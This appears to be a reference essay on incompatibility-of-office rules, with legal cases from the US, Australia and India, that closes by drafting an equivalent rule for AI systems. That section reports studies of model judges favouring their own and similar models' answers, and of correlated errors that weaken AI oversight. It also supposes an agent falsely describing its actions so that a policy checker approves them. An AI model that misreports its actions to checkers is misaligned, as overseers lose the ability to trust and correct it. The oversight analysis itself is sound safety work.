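The leading candidates for the American presidency in 2008 were all sitting senators. In *Why Our Next President May Keep His or Her Senate Seat* (2008), the legal scholar Seth Barrett Tillman argued that the winner would not have to resign from the Senate. He accepted that a senator cannot also be secretary of state, but he thought the Incompatibility Clause covered only appointed officials, who work under the president. In his view, a president is elected and presides over the executive branch, so he isn't under anyone.

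Tillman also argued that the clause was meant to prevent patronage, and a president who is also a senator has no need to win his own support with appointments. As historical evidence, he cited George Washington's acceptance of the key to the Bastille from the Marquis de Lafayette, a French officer, without asking Congress. The Constitution requires anyone who holds an office under the United States to get Congress's consent before taking a gift from a foreign state, so Tillman inferred that Washington didn't think he held one.

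Prakash, in *Why the Incompatibility Clause Applies to the Office of the President*, replied that the Constitution repeatedly calls the presidency an office. A president "shall hold his Office" for four years and swears to execute it faithfully. Prakash read "under the United States" as distinguishing federal posts from state ones. He also thought the key was a poor example, because Lafayette sent it as a personal tribute that he said he owed "as a son to my adopted father".

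Prakash's best argument is that leaving the president out of the phrase would have effects well beyond the Senate, because several other clauses use it. A president could accept money from a foreign king. The Senate could bar a convicted official from every federal office except the presidency and vice presidency. A president with a Senate seat could vote at his own impeachment trial. After the Civil War, Jefferson Davis, who had led the Confederacy, could have become president without the waiver from Congress that the Fourteenth Amendment required of rebels seeking lesser offices.

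Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment bars people from office if they engaged in insurrection after swearing to support the Constitution. In December 2023, Colorado's Supreme Court held that the presidency is an office under the United States and ruled Donald Trump off the state's primary ballot. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in March 2024. It held that states cannot enforce Section 3 against candidates for federal office, so it did not have to decide what "office" means.

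Tillman has since adjusted his argument. In the Heritage Foundation's essay, he and Josh Blackman distinguish appointed posts from elected ones. The Constitution forbids religious tests for any "Office or public Trust under the United States", and they think the elected posts are the public trusts. This answers one of Prakash's objections, that Tillman's first version would have let Congress require presidents to be Protestants. It doesn't resolve the problem of foreign gifts, because the clause on those mentions offices but not public trusts.

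Prakash's reading of the text is better. No president has tested the point, because Warren Harding, John F. Kennedy and Barack Obama all resigned from the Senate. But Tillman's appeal to purpose is stronger than it looks, and Australia's High Court reasoned similarly in *Re Lambie* (2018). The Australian constitution bars anyone with an "office of profit under the Crown" from parliament. Steve Martin, the paid, elected mayor of a Tasmanian city, was next in line for a Senate seat. The court let him take it because the executive government had no effective control over whether he kept his post as mayor or its pay.

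Whether the rule should cover the president depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. A president who sat in the Senate would add little to the risk of patronage, but he would be reviewing his own acts. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of 100 can sustain one, and a president with a Senate vote would need only 33 allies. He could also vote to confirm his own nominees. A drafter who wants to prevent this self-review should name the presidency in the rule.

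### Unpaid posts and military commissions

Many Commonwealth rules, unlike the American one, apply only to an office of profit, so disputes arise about people who turn down the money. Jaya Bachchan, a film actor and a member of India's upper house, became chair of Uttar Pradesh's Film Development Council in July 2004. The post came with an honorarium of 5,000 rupees a month, then about 110 dollars, and various allowances. She said she had never taken any of it. India's president disqualified her anyway in March 2006, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision two months later. The judges asked whether the office could bring its holder a profit, so her refusal made no difference.

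Counting a post even when its holder refuses the salary is strict, but otherwise a government could still reward members with prestige, a car and a staff. A drafter can avoid arguments over what counts as "profit" by leaving out the word, but the rule will then cover some trivial posts that need exceptions.

Military commissions raise a different problem because officers have to obey orders. The Heritage Foundation reports that the House of Representatives has vacated the seats of many members who took active-duty commissions, though not consistently. Neither Congress nor the courts have settled whether the rule covers reserve officers, who live mostly as civilians.

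According to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), 107 members of Congress belonged to the reserves in November 1973, and all but one of them were commissioned officers. Critics feared that the president could pressure these members, since he could call reservists to active duty without their consent and dismiss the commissioned ones at will.

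The 107 members made up a fifth of Congress, about the same share as the placemen in William III's House of Commons. But the president had little to give most of them or take away, because 73 were in the Retired Reserve and only 16 of those drew retirement pay. A simple count of posts therefore overstates the danger when most of the posts are worth almost nothing to the people who hold them.

A federal trial judge ruled that a reserve commission is an office under the Incompatibility Clause. The Supreme Court reversed on other grounds and did not decide that question. The Congressional Research Service's *Service by a Member of Congress in the U.S. Armed Forces* still treats the meaning of "office" as the central issue.

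The closest thing to a definition of an office comes from *U.S. v. Lane* (2006), a U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces case about Senator Lindsey Graham's service as a military appeals judge. The court borrowed a test that the Supreme Court uses to decide which officials need a formal appointment. Under that test, a post is an office if its holder exercises "significant authority" under federal law. Military appeals judges do, because they can overturn a conviction or reduce a sentence. The court declined to say whether Graham's reserve commission was also an office, and the law professor Michael Dorf asked on FindLaw why its reasoning would not cover the commission.

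The authority test works well for a drafter who wants to stop officials from reviewing their own acts. It would cover a deputy who signs permits in the minister's name, whatever his title. But it does little against patronage, because the posts that kings gave to placemen often involved no authority. A better test for that purpose is whether the executive can grant the post, withdraw it or change its pay.

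### When the bar begins

People often win elections while they still hold a forbidden post, so the rule must specify when it takes effect. Samuel Herrick of Ohio was a federal prosecutor when voters elected him to the House of Representatives. His term began in March 1817, but the new Congress didn't meet until December, and he remained a prosecutor for part of that time. In 1818 the House decided that he had been only a member-elect until it admitted him. He kept his seat because he had resigned as prosecutor before his admission. Since then, the American rule has in practice applied from the moment a member takes the oath.

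This leaves a gap for someone who takes a forbidden post after the term has begun but before swearing the oath. In a case like this in 1909, the House ruled that the seat was automatically vacant. A rule written in advance could just as easily have said that the oath ends the other appointment.

The Australian bar begins much earlier, at nomination. The constitution makes anyone with an office of profit under the Crown "incapable of being chosen". In April 1992 Phil Cleary, an independent, won a by-election for the Melbourne seat of Wills. He was a state school teacher on unpaid leave, and he resigned a few days after the vote, before the result was officially declared. In *Sykes v Cleary* (1992), the High Court held by six to one that this was too late, because the process of choosing a member starts with nomination and he was still a teacher then.

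The High Court applied the same reasoning to Hollie Hughes, although she had not been careless. She failed to win a Senate seat in 2016 and later accepted a part-time paid post on a federal tribunal. In 2017 the court disqualified one of the winners, and a recount put Hughes next. She had resigned from the tribunal as soon as the seat became available, but the court held that her months there disqualified her, because nobody had validly filled the seat and so the process of choosing a senator had never ended.

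Starting the bar early prevents officials from campaigning while they hold a post they could misuse to win votes, but it also makes candidates give up a job before they know whether they will win. Australia softens this for federal public servants, who can return to their jobs if they resign to stand and then lose. Without that kind of guarantee, an early bar mostly discourages teachers and clerks, who rely on their salaries and have little power to misuse. A drafter could start the bar at nomination for senior officials and at the oath of office for everyone else.

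### Acting appointments and the Library of Congress

A rule about holding offices may not cover someone who fills one temporarily. In 1926, Canada's acting ministers tried to avoid such a rule by serving only temporarily, and an American dispute that began in 2025 shows how long it can take to settle whether a temporary appointment is valid.

The Library of Congress does research for Congress, but the president appoints its head with the Senate's consent. The librarian in turn appoints the register of copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office and advises Congress. On 8 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog, President Trump dismissed the librarian, Carla Hayden. He named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general and formerly his personal lawyer, as acting librarian. The day after Hayden's dismissal, the Copyright Office released a report on the use of copyrighted work to train AI systems. One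 day later, the White House emailed the register, Shira Perlmutter, to say that she had lost her job "effective immediately".

The library's staff did not accept Blanche as acting librarian. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that the library's website listed another official, Robert Newlen, in that role. In court papers, the government called Blanche the acting librarian, while Perlmutter sued him as "the person claiming to be" the acting librarian.

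Blanche is not a member of Congress, so Perlmutter could not use the incompatibility clause and relied on the law of appointments. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets a president temporarily fill a vacancy in an executive agency with, among others, an official the Senate has already confirmed for another post. Holding two offices is therefore an ordinary way to cover a vacancy in the executive branch. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now*, Perlmutter argues that the library is not an executive agency and that only a lawful librarian can dismiss her. The Justice Department's *Reply in Support of Application for Stay* (2025) places both the librarian and the register in the executive branch.

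Two Democratic members of the House, Morelle and Raskin (2026), support the register in *Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle*. They argue that the framers gave Congress the power to create offices because British kings had used that power to build a patronage network. They add that a president who wants a different register can lawfully nominate a new librarian, who can dismiss her once the Senate approves the nomination.

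The government's position has some force, since it would be odd for a president to appoint the head of a purely legislative body. The House apparently found the arrangement confusing. Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026) reports that in June 2026 it passed a bill that would let Congress choose the librarian and give the president control over the choice of the register. But under the government's argument, a serving law officer would run the body that advises Congress on copyright, without a Senate vote on whether he should run it.

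The courts have not decided who is right. A trial judge refused to reinstate Perlmutter, but a federal appeals court let her stay while she pursued her case. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place on 30 June 2026, in a two-sentence order that expressly avoided the merits. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reports that Blanche was by then also acting attorney general, so he was claiming two acting posts at once. The administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. When Morelle and Raskin filed their brief in September 2026, the court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

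Much of this litigation concerns a gap that a few words could have filled. An incompatibility rule can cover anyone who performs the duties of an office, "whether permanently or for the time being". A government has much less room to argue that the rule does not apply if it also assigns borderline bodies, such as the library, to a branch and names the deputy who takes over during a vacancy.

### Several posts inside one branch

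By May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was also running the foreign aid agency USAID, looking after the national archives and serving as interim national security adviser. *Hats on hats* (Keith, 2025) reports that he joked at a cabinet meeting that Labor Day meant more to him "as someone with four jobs". He later gave up two of those jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Double duty* describes him as the first person since Henry Kissinger to be secretary of state and national security adviser at the same time.

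Rubio's combined posts do not break the American clause, because he had already left the Senate. Democratic senators complained mainly that nobody could do so much work. Combining the posts has an advantage, since a president may want one person to coordinate foreign policy.

The combination of USAID and the archives was harder to defend, because the archivist makes sure that agencies keep their records as the law requires. The Week's *Trump officials who hold more than one job* quotes the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), which warned that Rubio was running an agency that "may be failing" to do so while he held the post responsible for checking. Marta Lind would have the same conflict if she became auditor of her own quarries ministry. CREW's *Marco Rubio is simultaneously serving in three government roles* notes that Trump had also given four inspectors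 general second roles in his first term.

Courts in many American states apply a common-law rule that one person may not hold two public offices if one supervises or audits the other. Accepting the second office normally vacates the first. Federal statutes contain no such general ban, but a drafter can borrow the state rule, which depends on the relationship between the posts, whatever their branch. It would have barred Rubio from running the National Archives while letting him advise the president on security.

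### Finding someone who can sue

An association of present and former reservists who opposed the Vietnam War brought the case about the 107 members of Congress in the reserves. It asked the courts to strike those members from the reserve rolls and recover their reserve pay. The trial judge agreed with the association on the law but refused to order those remedies. The Supreme Court then held by six to three that the association had no standing, which means the right to bring a case because one has personally suffered harm. Because all citizens have the same interest in an independent Congress, the majority called its loss an abstract injury.

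The Court relied on a 1937 case in which a lawyer named Levitt tried to have Hugo Black removed from the Supreme Court under the ineligibility rule. The Court had turned Levitt away because he had only the general interest of a citizen and member of the bar.

The reasoning fits incompatibility rules poorly, because a legislator with divided loyalties usually harms the public as a whole. The government had gone further, arguing that only Congress could apply the clause because the Constitution makes each House the judge of the "Elections, Returns and Qualifications of its own Members". The Court did not need to decide that question. If the government was right, enforcing the clause in 1973 would have required members to act against a fifth of their colleagues.

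Graham's case reached a court because a particular person had a personal stake in it. Airman Charles Lane pleaded guilty to using cocaine and received four months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. Graham was one of three judges on the U.S. Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals who upheld the result in *United States v. Lane* (2004). When Lane appealed to a higher court, the government argued that he too lacked standing. The court rejected this, reasoning that if nobody affected could object, members of Congress could run whole departments and people subject to their decisions would have no remedy.

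The court threw out the first appeal and sent the case to a properly constituted panel for a fresh review, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Senator/Colonel/Judge Graham and the Incompatibility Clause* explains. Lane did not have to show that Graham had treated him unfairly. He was not freed, and his conviction still had to survive the new appeal.

Another airman, Keanu Ortiz, made a similar argument. One of the judges on his appeal, Colonel Martin Mitchell, also sat on the court that reviews convictions from the military commissions at Guantánamo Bay. In *Ortiz v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court allowed this by seven votes to two. Ortiz relied partly on a statute that keeps active-duty officers out of certain civil offices unless the law authorises them to serve, but the majority found that another statute authorised it. He also argued that Mitchell's higher rank on one court was incompatible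 with his lower rank on the other. The majority answered that the Constitution's rules on appointments concern how officials get their posts and do not limit how many posts they hold.

Lane and Ortiz both had standing, so their cases came out differently because of the rules involved. Graham was a member of Congress, and the text of the Constitution clearly bars members from holding federal office. Mitchell's two posts were both in military justice, and Congress had allowed him to hold them. The statute Ortiz cited also protects any action an officer takes in the course of assigned duties, so Ortiz might have gained nothing even if he had shown a breach.

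### Letting rivals and voters complain

Challenges are easier to bring in Australia, where any candidate or voter in an election can dispute the result by petition within 40 days. Ian Sykes, who brought the case against Cleary, was another candidate in Wills. He had won very few votes, but he did not have to prove an injury. The High Court declared the election void in November 1992. It could not give the seat to the next candidate, because the Liberal and Labor candidates were both disqualified as dual citizens. Wills went without a member until the general election of March 1993, when Cleary won the seat.

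After the 40 days, the House or Senate generally has to vote to send a member's case to the court. In *Alley v Gillespie* (2018), a defeated Labor candidate tried to avoid this by using an old right of private citizens to sue disqualified members for a small daily penalty. The High Court ruled that it could not award the penalty until the House or the court had settled the disqualification. So a government with a majority can often protect a member whose problem comes to light late.

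In India, the president, rather than parliament, decides whether a sitting member is disqualified, and must follow the opinion of the Election Commission, which runs the country's elections. Anyone can send the president a complaint. After Bachchan lost her seat, opponents targeted Sonia Gandhi, the leader of the governing Congress party, who chaired a council that advised the government. Gandhi resigned from parliament in March 2006 and won her seat back in a by-election that May.

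Dozens of other members faced complaints. India's constitution lets parliament exempt any office by ordinary law, and in August 2006 parliament protected these members by retroactively exempting more than fifty offices, including Gandhi's. The Supreme Court later upheld the law. Bachchan's case had ended before the exemptions passed. A drafter who wants to allow exemptions should rule out retroactive ones, or members will exempt themselves whenever the rule threatens their seats.

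The Election Commission can also make procedural mistakes. In 2015 Delhi's government made 21 members of the city's assembly parliamentary secretaries, junior posts that helped ministers. The president disqualified 20 of them in January 2018. Two months later the Delhi High Court restored their seats because the Commission had not given them a proper hearing. By then the case had taken nearly three years of the assembly's five-year term.

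### What each remedy deters

The threat of losing a seat deters members from taking a minor post, because they would be risking their careers. It is the strongest of the three remedies against patronage, and it gives defeated rivals a reason to look for breaches, as Sykes did. But it can also deprive voters of the representative they chose, as happened in Wills, where the winner lost his seat because he had been on unpaid leave from a school job.

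Losing the forbidden post deters hardly anyone, since a member who takes it and gives it up on request ends up no worse off than one who refused it. Making members repay the salary, as the reservists' opponents wanted, would add some deterrence. Loss of the post alone suits honest mistakes, especially if the rule sets a short deadline for choosing between the two offices.

Cancelling official acts deters the government that makes the appointment. After *Lane*, the Air Force had no reason to put another member of Congress on its appeals court, because that member's decisions would be cancelled. But the remedy has no effect when a post involves no official acts, and it can hurt people who relied on the acts it cancels.

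Applying it to votes in a legislature is also dangerous. If courts had cancelled the votes of all 107 reservists in 1973, every close vote in Congress would have been in doubt. In an 1869 case, Chief Justice Salmon Chase suggested that votes cast by a disqualified member remain valid, and India's constitution expressly provides for this. It therefore makes sense to cancel only acts done in the second post, as in the table.

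| Case | Loss of the seat | Loss of the post | Invalid acts in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, senator and military appeals judge | South Carolina loses a senator, and Lane is still bound by a ruling Graham helped to make | Graham stops judging, but his past rulings stand | Lane gets a new appeal, as the court ordered |
| Cleary, member of parliament and teacher on leave | Wills loses its member, as the court ordered | Nothing changes, because he had already resigned | Nothing changes, because he was not teaching |
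| Bachchan, member of parliament and film council chair | She leaves parliament, as the president ordered | She gives up an honorarium she said she never took | The council's decisions come into doubt, although nobody had objected to them |
| Blanche, deputy attorney general and claimed acting librarian | He has no seat to lose | Someone else runs the library | A dismissal that rests on his authority fails, and Perlmutter stays |

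## Writing an equivalent rule for AI systems

Suppose Marta Lind has left the land court. Her old ministry buys an AI system to grant or refuse permits, and the court's clerks later happen to choose the same product to decide routine appeals. An incompatibility rule written for people would allow this, even though the villagers' next appeal will go to the system that granted the permit.

The five questions for a drafter still apply here, though several of the answers change.

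### The dangers that remain

The objection to reviewing one's own work applies to AI systems almost unchanged. Lind might have upheld her own permit out of pride or to protect her career. An AI system could wrongly uphold its own permit without either motive, because if it misread a contour map when granting the permit, it will probably misread the same map on appeal. A second judgement is still useful as long as it can differ from the first.

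A minister can't win over an AI system with a post in the customs service, but whoever can retrain, instruct or replace the system has a similar and stronger power over it. William III's placemen could vote against him and accept the loss of their posts, while a retrained system produces the new answers. A minister may not even need to retrain it. Suppose a supplier offers ten versions of its appeals system, which uphold between 60 and 85 per cent of permits on a set of trial cases. A minister who may choose the version can pick the one at 85 per cent without giving anybody an improper instruction. A rule for AI therefore has to restrict who controls the reviewing system as well as which system does the reviewing.

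Drafters should not count on software to defend its institution, as Madison expected ambitious officials to do. The complaint about divided attention mostly disappears, because an operator can run a thousand copies of a system at once. Public confidence still matters, but while villagers could see Lind's name on both doors, someone has to tell them which system a court uses.

Dispersing power may matter more than before, because if many offices use similar AI systems, a person refused by one will tend to be refused by all. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this for hiring in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They had 20 language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked people at random,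 about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people were presumably poor candidates anyone would have rejected, so the gap between the two figures overstates the harm.

### The tasks to keep apart

A government could use AI to draft quarry regulations, apply them to each application, and review disputes. The strictest rule would require a different AI system for each task.

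That is probably more than the villagers need. If one system both drafts and applies the regulations, it may read an ambiguous sentence the way it meant it when drafting, and nobody will notice that quarry owners read it differently. This is a loss, but a separate reviewer can correct it, and having one system do both jobs makes decisions more consistent. If the reviewing system also granted the permits, the country has Lind's conflict again. If it drafted the regulations, the country has the problem that Richard McGonnell took from Guernsey to Strasbourg, which was that the judge in his planning appeal had presided over the adoption of the plan. So the priority is to keep review separate from the other two tasks.

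The rule must also define when a system is doing an office's work rather than only helping. A title is a poor guide, as it was for deputies who signed permits in the minister's name. If the court's judges accept the system's recommendation in 97 appeals out of 100, the system is deciding appeals, even if a judge signs each one.

### Models that grade their own answers

Most of the evidence on self-review comes from experiments in which models grade answers, a common way to test AI because human graders are slow and expensive. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked. The same eight models then ranked all the answers without seeing which model had written each one.

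A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To account for this, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. In a list of eight, models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by margins from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

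Looking only at how highly each model ranked its own answers would have been misleading. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and ranked them above only 18.8 and 30.2 per cent of their competitors, but that was still higher than the other models ranked them. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4 per cent of competitors, but the panel as a whole also rated its answers best by a wide margin. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier studies, which could judge a model biased for correctly preferring its better work.

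Hiding the authors' names did not prevent the bias, and showing them on 200 of the questions reduced it slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Written marking criteria also made almost no difference, since the bias was 1.26 places when the models ranked a sample without them. So a court could not prevent this bias by removing the system's name from the file or by giving the reviewing system a checklist.

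Familiarity with the text probably explains why judge models favour candidates from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran 9,312 comparisons with four older model families. Although no model judged its own text, a candidate got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. The judge models also assigned roughly twice as much probability to each fragment of text from their own family as to each fragment from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 per cent, though that does not prove familiarity caused it.

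Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers in the medical experiment, so a model that ranked its own answer higher than the other seven models did may sometimes have been right. The villagers would still have reason to complain, because their appeal would go to the reviewer most inclined to agree with the decision.

Using a different model as the judge does not necessarily remove the bias, because a judge may favour models similar to itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much two models' answers agreed on multiple-choice versions of the questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84 on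 a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that reflects differences in accuracy, but after allowing for them the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right on 71 per cent of questions and a Llama model right on 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice test, 51 per cent to 41.

### Two checks that miss the same permits

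Even an impartial reviewer adds little if it misses the same errors as the first decision-maker. Suppose the ministry receives 1,000 unlawful applications in a year. Its system misses 10 per cent of them and so grants 100 unlawful permits. The court's system then reviews every permit and also has a miss rate of 10 per cent.

If the two systems' misses are unrelated, the court's system misses 10 of the 100, so 1 per cent of the unlawful applications get through both checks. In general, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each system's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. The first term is the chance for unrelated systems, and the second adds the overlap. With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, the chance is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent.

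| Correlation between misses | Unlawful permits that pass both checks | Share of the ministry's misses that the court also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

Both systems are 90 per cent accurate in every row, so a buyer who looks only at accuracy could not tell the rows apart.

Measured correlations between good models are close to the value in the third row. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses where a trusted answer existed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation and an error rate of 8 per cent, the formula implies that the second model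 misses about 60 per cent of what the first one misses.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger collection of older models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

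Adding more models hardly helps. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their votes with the majority of 100 human annotators. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

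All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli estimated that only 6.8 per cent of the loss on this test came from some questions being hard for every model.

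The problem also seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Kim and colleagues found the same in all three of their datasets.

A weaker model can therefore be the better second check. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models whose weights anyone can download. The small models were wrong about a third of the time. By the same kind of calculation, one of them would have missed about 45 per cent of a leading model's errors, fewer than another leading model would. It would also have wrongly disagreed with the leading model on about 30 per cent of all cases. That is tolerable if a person can settle each disagreement, but not if every disagreement cancels a permit.

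### What counts as one holder

Unlike an incompatibility rule for people, which never has to define a person, a rule for AI has to define what counts as one system. The drafter can choose among at least four definitions, each of which would permit some pairings that the rule is meant to prevent.

| Two systems are one holder if they share | What the rule misses | What it forbids needlessly |
|---|---|---|
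| A running copy | Two copies of one model that review each other | Very little |
| Trained weights, the numbers that training sets | Retrained versions, and different models with the same blind spots | Very little |
| A model family | Unrelated models with the same blind spots | Relatives that differ as much as strangers do |
| A developer | Models from different companies with the same blind spots | Dissimilar products from one company |

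A running copy of a model is the closest equivalent to a person, but it is the worst unit to base the rule on. The ministry and the court could comply by taking out two subscriptions to the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared errors on questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. The errors in two answers from the same model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the setting, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for different models. Telling one copy to be sceptical may help a little, but it would still share the other's blind spots.

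Defining the holder by its weights closes this gap if the definition also covers weights derived from a common set. Otherwise the court could briefly retrain the ministry's model and call the result a new system. Hossain and colleagues trained two AI judges from one Qwen model, changing only the random starting point. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

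A rule could also cover models from the same family or developer, but these categories track shared errors less well than one might expect. The evidence from Awuni and colleagues supports a family rule against favouritism. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference in shared errors between models of the same family and others. Kim and colleagues did find that two models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. In the 2026 data from Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google.

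Models can also be connected without their names showing it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Every definition in the table would let this pair review each other, except the second if whoever applied it was very well informed.

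A better rule combines a fixed ban with a test. Shared weights disqualify a pair automatically, as a named post does in Britain's schedule of forbidden offices, and the test catches pairs that behave alike without sharing weights. A ban on using one developer for both offices can conflict with such a test. By the formula, one of the three Gemini models, each right about 87 per cent of the time, would miss roughly half of another's errors, while the models from three different developers would miss about 60 per cent of each other's. The ban would rule out the first pairing and allow the second, even though the second would miss more errors. Using one developer for both offices is still a concern because it can change both systems at once, but that is a problem of control and calls for a rule about companies.

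### Static and dynamic separation of duty

Computer security has long dealt with roles held by accounts rather than people. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* gives the relevant entry in the American government's catalogue of security controls. The entry is meant to reduce the risk that someone abuses their access "without collusion". For example, staff who manage access should not also run the audit.

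*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines a static separation-of-duty policy as one that requires at least a set number of users to cooperate to have all the permissions for a sensitive task. Administrators usually enforce such a policy by giving people roles, which are named bundles of permissions, and declaring some roles mutually exclusive. Kuhn (1997), at the American standards agency NIST, analysed how these exclusions could implement the policy.

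A static exclusion works like an incompatibility rule: no user may ever have both roles. A dynamic exclusion lets a user have both roles but not use them together, for example on the same payment. A clerk who enters payments on Monday may approve a colleague's on Tuesday, but never her own. This works like recusal, except that the software blocks the second step, so nobody has to ask the clerk to stand aside.

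Recusal would work as badly for an AI system as it did for Lind if the ministry used one model for the whole country. A dynamic rule that treats each running copy as a separate user would let a new copy of the same model hear every appeal. If the rule treated the weights as the user instead, every appeal would have to go to a different model, which amounts to a static rule. The dynamic rule becomes useful when the ministry has two models. One could assess permits in the north and hear appeals from the south, while the other did the reverse. Neither would review its own decisions, and the ministry would not need a third model.

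Role names can be misleading, as official titles can. Suppose "assessor" and "reviewer" are mutually exclusive, but a third role, "maintenance", has every permission so that engineers can fix faults. An account with the maintenance role would pass a check for conflicting role names but could still grant a permit and reject an appeal against it. A tester should therefore list the permissions that a harmful act requires, then find the smallest number of holders who together have them all.

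Say that pushing through an unlawful permit takes four permissions, which the ministry and court have given to four accounts.

| Account | Permission | Runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Change the permit criteria | Model A |
| Permit assessor | Grant a permit | Model A |
| Appeals assistant | Decide an appeal | Model B |
| Records agent | Edit the case file | Model B |

A process might need approvals from four AI accounts that run on two models, both developed by one company. For a bad decision to pass, four holders must fail if each account is a holder, two if each model is, and one if the company is. The permissions are the same in each case, so a claim that a process "needs four approvals" means little until somebody has defined the holder.

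The count also has to span every computer system involved, because the court's administrators may see only the appeals assistant and the ministry's only the assessor. The NIST entry advises organisations to consider all their systems together, since a violation can cross from one to another. A stricter policy takes more work to test. If it requires at least three holders, the tester must check that no two accounts can do the task between them, and 200 accounts make 19,900 pairs.

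### Published designs for AI agents

Several designs published in 2026 apply the three branches of government to large groups of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *AgentCity* (2026) gives lawmaking to agents, execution to ordinary software and judging to people. The agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular jobs. People set the rules for scoring the agents' performance and the thresholds for freezing their work. If the human judges don't act on a warning, automatic freezes still stop the suspect work.

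This arrangement guards well against self-review, because the judge is a different kind of office-holder from the lawmaker. A vote for a law by a hundred agents would be less reassuring, since they might all be copies of one model and share its errors.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) relies on program code instead. Contracts that run automatically limit each agent role to its permitted operations, and the agents that plan the work cannot carry it out. This resembles the half of Virginia's 1776 rule that dealt with functions. The same model could still fill two roles, so a drafter who adopted this design would have to add a rule against that.

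*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for companies' computer systems, is the most useful of these designs for a drafter because it identifies where its own separation could break down. Agents propose actions, and a separate layer checks them against written policies. A policy engineer drafts the policies, two other people sign them, and the agents cannot edit the company's policy repository. An attacker would have to impersonate both signatories to change the policies.

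But if an agent describes an action falsely, the checking layer will apply the correct policy to the wrong facts and approve the action every time. The model therefore requires other components to confirm the decisive facts, or the checking layer to collect them itself. Lind's land court would have the same problem if its system worked only from a summary written by the ministry's system. The court would then uphold nearly everything, even if it were independent of the ministry.

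### A draft clause

The following text is this reference's own draft. No legislature or standards body has adopted it.

> 1. The same AI system may not, even temporarily, do the work of both an office that makes rules or decisions and an office that reviews them.
> 2. Two systems count as the same if they run on the same trained weights or on weights derived from a common set.
> 3. Two systems also count as the same if the reviewing system misses more than half of the other system's errors on test cases that the national auditor writes and keeps secret.
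> 4. No office may choose, instruct, retrain or withdraw the system that reviews its decisions.
> 5. The reviewing system must work from the original evidence.
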